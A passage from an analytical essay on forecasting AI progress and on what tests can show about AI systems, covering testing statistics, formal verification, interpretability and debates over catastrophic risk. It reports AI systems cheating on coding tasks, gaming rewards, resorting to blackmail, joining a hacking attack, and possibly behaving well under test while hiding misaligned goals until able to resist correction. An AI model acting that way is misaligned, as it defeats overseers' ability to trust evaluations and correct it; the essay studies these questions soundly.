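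Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon will jump from a week to a month without any unusual gain in ability, and the jump will look like evidence for an accelerating curve. Where difficulty rises steeply with task length, steady gains in ability would look like a plateau. So even the observation that is supposed to distinguish the curves needs an auxiliary assumption about how difficulty changes with task length.

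Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a constant unit like the degree Celsius. Scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Any curve that keeps rising can be made into a straight line by rescaling the vertical axis, so on this view "ability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning. That seems right about ability in general, but a claim about the length of software task a model can complete is more definite. People can use it to estimate when AI could do a month-long software project without deciding how much "ability" the project takes.

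### Changing the tasks

The choice of tasks affects the speed of the trend as well as its level. For models since 2023, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131 days. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no external tools, and developers have not focused on training for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

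The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Faisal, one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models are therefore improving on tasks that require judgement too, but there are too few such tasks to fit a curve. Also in November, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

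A trend in AI performance on checkable software tasks is good evidence about tasks of that kind. To extend it to research or management, a forecaster needs a reason, beyond the trend itself, to think that AI's abilities in those areas grow together with its ability to do checkable software tasks.

### What causes add to the curve

Someone who knows nothing about why a trend exists might expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Astral Codex Ten recommends this rule, known as Lindy's law, as a default. If AI has been improving on this trend for seven years, the chance that the trend ends within two more is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But this chance depends on when the trend began. Reasoning models are about two years old, and if they started a new trend, the chance is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%.

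Knowing what causes a trend makes forecasts of it better, as Astral Codex Ten argues. Epidemiologists can predict that an epidemic will level off before new cases start to slow, because they know how many people are left to infect. For AI, forecasters can count data centres under construction and estimate how long spending can keep rising. They know much less about training data, because researchers keep finding new ways to generate it when the supply runs short, and nobody knows how long that will continue.

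Some causal arguments predict a slowdown. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, started with a small share of developers' computing power, so they could expand it much faster than the total. Raising its share from 1% to 50% multiplies its computing power by 50 even if the total stays fixed, but after that the share can at most double. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that growth would therefore probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

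AI's contribution to AI research, by contrast, tends to speed progress up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence, most of which Anthropic then redacted. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. He argues that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would prevent acceleration, but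 that a shortage could still do so later.

Developers can test both arguments before the horizon curves separate, because they know what share of their computing power goes to reinforcement learning and whether experiments are starting to queue for chips. If the share has stopped rising and the horizon still doubles every few months, the first argument has failed. If the queues lengthen and progress slows while AI does more of the research, the feedback is weaker than it looked in October 2026.

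## What tests of present AI systems show about untested behaviour

"This system never helps anyone build a weapon" is a general law about an AI system. It covers every input the system could receive. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so no number of passed tests can prove the law, though a single failure refutes it. Passed tests can still support an upper bound on how often the system fails, if the tests resemble actual use, the system behaves the same way in both, and its developer does not replace it.

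### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of uses, and testers draw n uses independently and at random from the conditions in which people will use it. The probability of no failures in the n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about one in 1,000. At any higher rate, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons whose patients have not yet suffered a particular complication.

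Turning the bound into a probability that the rate is low requires a prior. If all rates from 0 to 1 were equally probable beforehand, the rate now has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. Jeffreys' prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and gives about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that such "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever the tester already knows. Here the two results differ by less than a factor of two.

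The same 3,000 tests favour "the system never fails" over "it fails once in 1,000 uses" by 20 to 1, or 13 decibans, but over "it fails once in a million uses" by only 1.003 to 1. If people use the system 10 million times a day, one failure in a million uses still means ten failures a day. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

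The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 questions, each in 100 wordings, and the system always treats the wordings of a question alike, the testers have in effect run only 30 tests. The bound is then about one failure in ten uses.

### Why very small failure rates are out of reach

A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether testing could ever show that software meets such a requirement.

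They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant, unknown rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about the rate, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives 1/2, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer with a favourable prior needs fewer clean hours, but then nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. In the simplest version of the model, each clean hour adds one hour to the median time to failure, so someone who wants a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must start with a prior median of 999,000 hours.

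Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because testing reveals the frequent faults first. In one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time to failure less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more hours of use. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. They wrote that other doubts matter more with longer tests, such as whether testers can trust the software that runs and marks the tests. If the marking software has a 1 in 100 chance of missing the failure in question, a clean record of any length leaves at least that much doubt. They also noted that they had never set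 a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

For AI, the billion-hour standard is at most an analogy. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) explains that researchers have no accident statistics for a loss of control over AI, no clear list of the ways it could happen and no reason to expect conditions to stay the same. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system.

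### When the tests do not resemble use

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

Even a small mismatch between the tests and real use can make the bound far too low. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind that the testers never thought of. Their 3,000 tests without a failure limit the failure rate in the other 99% of uses to one in 1,000, but the system might fail every time in the remaining 1%. The overall failure rate could then be about 1.1%, which is 11 times the supposed bound. Another million tests of the familiar kinds could not rule out an overall rate of 1%.

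In red-teaming, testers deliberately search for inputs that make a system misbehave, so the 3/n rule doesn't directly bound the failure rate in ordinary use. If they knew that their inputs cause failures 100 times as often as ordinary ones, 3,000 attempts without a failure would imply an ordinary failure rate of at most one in 100,000. But testers have to estimate the factor of 100 from known kinds of failure, and it may be quite wrong for a new kind.

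Testers cannot sample some situations. No AI system has had the power to override human decisions across a society, so nobody has observed how one behaves with that power. Testers can simulate such a situation, as long as the system does not notice that it is a simulation.

### When the system can recognise a test

Ravens do not change colour when a naturalist looks at them. An AI system receives information that may differ between tests and use, and its behaviour can depend on that information. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about this case. It has three assumptions:

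1. Testers observe the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The system may act differently depending on clues about whether someone is testing it.
3. At least two hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test of this kind can show which of the two hypotheses is true, because each possible result has the same probability under both. Any rule for reaching a verdict from the results is therefore just as likely to reach a given verdict under one hypothesis as under the other.

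The third assumption matters most, because it and the first are enough to yield the conclusion, as they were for black and "blite" ravens. The second describes something that could cause the third to be true of a real system. Santos-Grueiro states that the theorem is conditional and that tests remain informative. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one harmless policy when its instructions signalled an evaluation and another when they did not. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they are common.

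A simulation in the same paper shows how much a good test record can understate failures in use. A software agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. Visible guardrails line the bridge in every test layout, but in use they are missing half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut wherever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, which would have justified an upper bound of about one failure in 7,000 for the second. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

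Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on this effect. A system's behaviour can differ between tests and use only to the extent that the system can tell them apart. If its best guess about whether it is being tested is right 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, its probability of any given behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore make their results more trustworthy by making tests look like use, but the resemblance must be extremely close. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points requires that the system guess right at most 50.05% of the time. The limit also covers only how often behaviour differs, not how much harm it does, so a system that misbehaved just once, when nobody could stop it, would easily satisfy it.

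There is some evidence that awareness of testing affects results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had been through extra training on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Navaie goes further and warns that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. Invented numbers help to show what is right about this:

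| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Misaligned, hides it in tests | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned, does not hide it | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

An aligned system here is one that pursues the goals its designers intended. The clean record raises the probabilities of alignment and hidden misalignment in the same proportion. The total probability of misalignment falls from 0.40 to 0.18, so testing was worth doing. Most of the remaining probability of misalignment is for hidden misalignment, which more testing will not find.

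### When a more capable system takes over

Developers keep replacing their models, so most forecasts about AI concern systems that nobody has tested. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a method that has produced good systems will do so again. By the rule of succession, an observer who starts with no opinion about the method and sees five well-behaved models should still assign a one in seven chance that the sixth will not be well behaved. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the rule treats the new system as another draw from the same population, and nobody has a way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Even a small repair to a program can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

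Some philosophers argue from misbehaviour in present AI systems that later ones will be more dangerous. One of their examples is an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. It earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle endlessly through a few of them instead of finishing the race. Another is the ChatGPT of early 2023, which confidently stated falsehoods although OpenAI had trained it to be truthful. Neither failure looks like a lack of ability. Circling for points, for example, was harder than racing. They conclude that misalignment is hard to predict and fix, occurs under different training methods, and is to some degree the default result of machine learning. They expect it to get worse as systems become more capable, because such systems will find more ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, and their work will be harder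 to check.

Two systems picked because they misbehaved are weak support for a generalisation about other systems. They can refute the claim that training always produces what designers want, but they can't show how often it fails. Anyone who doubts that an old model's good test results apply to a new model should also doubt that its failures do. Failures can also disappear as models become more capable. Early ChatGPT insisted that 47 is larger than 64, and a model that generalises better from its training should make fewer such errors.

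The argument is stronger where it relies on a mechanism. If designers reward something that only approximates their goal, a better optimiser will exploit the difference more fully, whatever training method they use. Großmann reports that METR investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their intended task. This fits the argument, because an agent needs considerable ability to misbehave in this way.

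The gravest part of the argument is that a future system will understand its situation, behave well until it is strong enough, and then resist correction. The boat race offers almost no support for this claim, which assumes that the system will have lasting goals, that these will differ from its designers' goals, and that it will see an advantage in hiding them. Each assumption may be true, but observing failures that nobody tried to hide does little to test them. Present cases therefore give good reason to expect that misalignment will persist in more capable systems and do more damage, but much less reason to assign any particular probability to catastrophe.

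### Infinitely many misaligned rivals

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no research can reliably establish that a language model is aligned, even if the model is fixed. Arvan's Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), starts from the fact that people can put a model in an unlimited number of situations, of which researchers observe a tiny subset. The article compares two functions that a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both functions. The date has passed, but a function with a later date or a different condition would fit just as well, and there are infinitely many such functions.

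This argument is Goodman's riddle applied to software, and the obvious reply is that it applies to all induction. Infinitely many theories on which gravity stops at some future date fit the evidence, yet engineers still build bridges. The number of rival theories does not determine how probable they are, since infinitely many hypotheses can share a total probability of one in a billion. There are also infinitely many functions on which a model behaves badly in some tests and perfectly afterwards. Arvan proposes to control AI as societies control people, through policing and incentives, but this remedy has the same problem, because every law-abiding citizen's record also fits the hypothesis that the citizen will obey the law only until 2030.

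So Arvan needs a reason to give the misaligned rivals more weight than we give to the hypothesis that gravity will end. The reason Arvan mentions is that a system with goals its designers would reject does best by concealing them until it can act on them. The hypothesis that a system will be truthful only until it gains power is therefore much more serious than the hypothesis that it will be truthful only until some arbitrary date. Gaining power would give a system with hidden goals a reason to change its behaviour, whereas nothing about feathers would make ravens change colour in 2061.

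It still does not show that the hypothesis is probable, because it describes what a misaligned strategist would do, not how often training produces one. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Some think training favours simple functions, because the learning process finds them more easily, and that a function with a hidden exception is more complicated. Others reply that the simplest function may be the wrong one. If human raters reward answers they believe, "say what the raters believe" may be no more complicated than "say what is true", and it fits the raters' mistakes better. Arvan's opening examples, such as the Microsoft chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor, also fit poorly with perfect concealment, since those systems misbehaved openly.

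### What formal verification can offer

Nobody could test every pair of numbers a processor might have to divide. After a faulty division circuit led to a $475 million recall in 1994, Intel turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design against an exact specification. A proof can cover untested inputs, so it seems to offer a way past the limits of testing.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that for AI alignment no procedure can have all three of the following properties:

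- **Soundness**: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness**: it certifies every aligned system, for all possible inputs.
- **Tractability**: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal assumes that the systems can be complex enough to compute a very wide range of functions, and that alignment concerns all inputs. Under these assumptions, for any finite set of inputs, an aligned and a misaligned system could agree on every input in the set. Agarwal then argues that checking even simple properties of an ordinary neural network is a type of problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, but Agarwal notes that today's language models are not strictly such systems because their memory and precision are limited.

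The other part concerns information. Suppose each system answers "yes" to any number between 0 and 1 that is above its threshold, and call a system aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those thresholds. A procedure that never tests a number in that gap must either certify both systems, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete. Here a procedure could test 0.05 or read the threshold from the code, but the example stands for large networks, where nobody knows which input to test or where in the code to look. The impossibility does not depend on this example, because the computational part alone rules out having all three properties at once.

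Agarwal also describes what becomes possible when one demand goes:

| Demand relaxed | What becomes possible | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact proofs of simple properties for small networks, such as controllers | Larger systems, since the time needed can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | A fast guarantee for every input in a limited region | All inputs outside the region |
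| Soundness | Statistical assurance from tests | Rare failures, and whether the tests measure the right thing |

Agarwal tried a fast, sound method on a small network with two inputs. It certified a property over 49% of the intended region but was inconclusive over 64% of it. These are worst-case limits on a general procedure, and as Großmann says, they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. The greater obstacle may be the specification, because nobody has defined "acts as its designers intended" as exactly as division is defined. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

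### Evidence from training and from inside the system

A biologist who wants to know whether ravens are blite can study how feathers form pigment, without waiting for 2061. For AI, the nearest equivalents are examining the record of how developers trained a system and studying its internal workings.

Knowing how a model was trained mainly affects the prior. If developers know that they rewarded a model for answers that raters liked, they have reason to suspect flattery and can design tests for it. A record of which methods led to which failures would also help, but Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that engineers had hardly begun to keep one for ordinary software. They also found that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

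Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. In activation patching, researchers replace some of the network's internal activity with activity recorded on another input and see whether the output changes. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that such methods give causal evidence and can expose deceptive reasoning that behavioural tests miss. Such evidence could help distinguish hidden misalignment from alignment when a clean behavioural record cannot. In the invented example, the odds of hidden misalignment against alignment were 1 to 6 both before and after the tests. If an internal check found no sign of misalignment in 95% of aligned systems and 30% of those that hide their misalignment, a clean result would lower the odds to about 1 to 19.

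That 30% is hard to measure. Researchers can train models to conceal something and see how often the check catches them, but they then have to assume that concealment looks similar when it arises unplanned. Physicists who use fluids to learn about black holes rely on the same sort of assumption. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* also acknowledges that the methods are hard to apply to large models and that a network's internal features may not correspond to human concepts. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a feature reflects lasting alignment rather than a habit that holds only under test conditions. Arvan's objection also applies here, because researchers record internal activity on a finite number of inputs. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, experts have recently been debating the value of the whole field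 more intensely.

A good training record, clean tests and a clean internal check together support more confidence than any one of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini expected such combinations to help, but not dramatically, and the three may share a weakness. If the same team chose the training data, wrote the tests and built the internal check, all three could miss a kind of failure that the team never considered.

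## How to assess theories and probabilities about future AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think training gives an AI goals that nobody chose or can predict. They expect the AI to behave mostly helpfully while it is weak, but to kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals once it is more powerful than humanity.

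Nobody can test that conclusion directly, because no superintelligence exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but say that a theory about what training does should at least predict something about the systems developers have already trained. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the debate, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it endangers humanity.

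### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six present-day cases that they think fit the theory that AIs have "alien drives". The cases include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. objects that some of this behaviour, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, is not human at all. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, given the harm humans have done to one another.

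Both sides have trouble treating evidence from present models consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", since developers train them to sound friendly whatever is going on inside. But if cheating supports their theory, an absence of cheating must count against it, at least slightly. They can reply that the two observations need not count equally. If the chance of seeing a model cheat is 30% when AIs have alien drives and 10% when they do not, cheating favours alien drives by 3 to 1, while an absence of cheating counts against them by only about 1.3 to 1. This reply is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts that present systems can provide evidence against the theory.

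Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say it would "most naturally predict" that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. S.K. denies that the theory predicts this, arguing that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model with alien goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, the absence of plots supports neither side.

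One reader of Barnett and colleagues defended purely logical arguments, on the grounds that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Being hard to test also does not make a claim false. If we cannot test "a superintelligence would kill us", we cannot test "a superintelligence would spare us" either, and the difficulty cannot count against both. But an untested theory stays at its prior probability, so Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain, must get their confidence from their argument about training.

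That argument relies on an analogy with evolution. Nobody watching natural selection act on our ancestors could have predicted that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection acts only on genes, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in a network directly, which is more like how a person learns. The values people learn are often predictable. For example, children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest usually condemn it too. As with fluids and black holes, the analogy provides support only if evolution and AI training share the mechanism that matters, and the two sides dispute whether they do.

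Barnett and colleagues give the analogy of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but we dismiss the idea unless we have specific evidence for it. We can do so because we have met many people who bring cookies to work. We have no such experience with superintelligences, so we cannot use the example to set a prior for them.

Neither side's past predictions settle much. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes Yudkowsky's old guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or how easily developers would get them to behave well. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares point to their years of warnings that AI would become general and act on its own, which many people doubted. That success favors them over the doubters, but not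 over Mechanize, whose founders also expect AIs powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances.

Some sceptical arguments also depend on what a theory predicted, because missing signs count against it only to the extent that it implied they would have appeared by now. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years without any sign of self-improving AI called for a Bayesian update towards scepticism. Within a year, METR had concluded that AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, though this is well short of the runaway improvement El Louadi had in mind.

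The disagreement over testing is partly about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between AI too weak to kill us and AI that would succeed if it tried, with only one attempt at crossing it. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. If Barnett and colleagues are right, people will be able to test the theory more and more severely while they can still act on the results, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive test will come too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

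### Writing the predictions down first

Much of this argument concerns what the theories predicted all along, and people are bad at answering that once they know the result. A better procedure has four steps:

1. State the theory and name its rivals, instead of comparing it with a catch-all.
2. Write down what each theory predicts about systems that researchers can test soon.
3. Estimate the likelihoods before anyone sees the results.
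4. Check whether the results depend on one another.

The last step is the easiest to forget, and it can matter more than all the others. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and five reports each favour it by 2 to 1. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. The odds become 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%. If all five describe the same fact, they multiply the odds by 2 only once, and the probability is about 18%. Most real cases lie in between. If the first report favours the theory by 2 to 1 and each later one favours it by only 1.2 to 1, given the earlier ones, the probability is about 32%.

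For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 human AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and nine in ten of them answered between 0% and 70%. The models agreed much more closely than the researchers did, but 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements and may echo what people have written, including published polls. Someone who already knows the polls should therefore learn very little from the models' answers.

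### One finding and three theories

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the abstract, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the models said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

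A pessimist can read this as support for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a small change in training produced a broad range of behaviour that was not in the training examples. *AI in 2025* instead calls it good news, on balance, to have discovered that bad traits go together in current models, presumably because good traits go together too, so developers can spread good behaviour by training on a few examples of it.

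To compare these readings, we need named theories and likelihoods. Two candidates are "alien drives" and "human drives". A third comes from *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which holds that present methods are already making AIs do what their developers intend. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Result of training on insecure code | Alien drives | Human drives | Aligned by default |
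|---|---|---|---|
| The model only writes worse code | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| It acts like a human villain in many areas | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| It acts strangely in many areas, in no human pattern | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the second row describes what happened, the finding favours human drives over alien drives by 1.5 to 1, and both of them over alignment by default by at least 3 to 1. But if someone reports only that the model misbehaved in many areas, which combines the last two rows, the finding favours alien drives over human drives by 0.60 to 0.50. The more detailed description is better because it leaves out less of the evidence. Even so, people could argue about which row applies. An AI that wants to enslave humanity sounds like a film villain, but someone determined to call it alien could choose the third row and claim a ratio of 6 to 1 in favour of alien drives.

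This is why people have to choose the categories and numbers before they see the result. Anyone who fills in such a table afterwards, as here, will be tempted to make a favourite theory look good. The next experiment offers a fairer test because people on each side can state their probabilities now. The hopeful reading predicts that a model trained on a narrow set of unusually honest answers will also behave better elsewhere.

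Even clear evidence for alien drives would support only part of the case for doom. A review in Lawfare says that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly warn that evidence for one step in such a story does not automatically support the whole story. Suppose this evidence raises the probability that a superintelligence would be misaligned from 0.4 to 0.5, while the probability that a misaligned one would wipe us out stays at 0.3. The probability of both then rises only from 0.12 to 0.15.

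### Where stated probabilities come from

Figures like these are common in AI policy debates, where they are usually not labelled as invented. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a given number is right.

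One way to estimate a probability is by induction from similar cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as similar cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether we could lose control of a superintelligence.

Another way is to deduce the number from a model that both people trust. Scientists can do something like this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

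That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters put it at or near zero.

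Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Rose Hadshar summarises in a post written with the tournament's organisers, is an attempt to do better by breaking the question into steps. Carlsmith gave these probabilities for events by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically is possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
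| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of it seeks power and does damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 14%. If each probability were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 6%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 25%. Listing the steps partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, because a critic can say which number is wrong and why, but it does not make the answer reliable.

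The most important objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, made in a reader's comment under it, is that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether policies should also do good if it is high. Another comment supports their case. A government needs to know how much a policy would *change* the risk, and there is no clear baseline for a world without safety work, because getting an AI to do what people want is also part of making a product anyone will buy.

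Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these particular estimates lack justification and that a democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of them, though they do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. Their criticism seems right about a "3%" given without supporting reasons. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so the criticism does not show that the risk is small. A government that does nothing also relies on a probability, even if it does not state one.

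### Scoring forecasters

We might still trust forecasters who cannot explain their probabilities if they have often been right. Two common measures of their accuracy are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p gets a Brier score of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher scores are better.

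Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose someone believes the probability is q but states p. The score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is lowest when p equals q.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such rule can identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never states anything below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

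These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, and about 1,000 if all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%. Larger exaggerations can be detected with even fewer questions. If someone gives a probability of 1% to each of a series of independent events whose real probability is one in a million, it would be good evidence of a mistake if none of about 300 such events happened. But nobody can assemble 300 questions similar to whether AI will cause extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, even if fewer questions are needed than they suggest.

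They also say that the logarithmic score encourages inflated forecasts, because someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates will therefore prefer the high end. This distorts forecasts less than it sounds, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should state about 0.5%. That average is their probability, and they need it to weigh costs and benefits.

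Forecasts about 2050 or 2100 can't be checked yet, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that those who did this well also gave lower estimates of risk. This may not mean that better forecasters worry less, because the skilled forecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who have often discussed these questions together. Where there is little evidence to find, reciprocal scoring may mainly reward knowing the consensus.

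### What the tournament found

The tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts. Their median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

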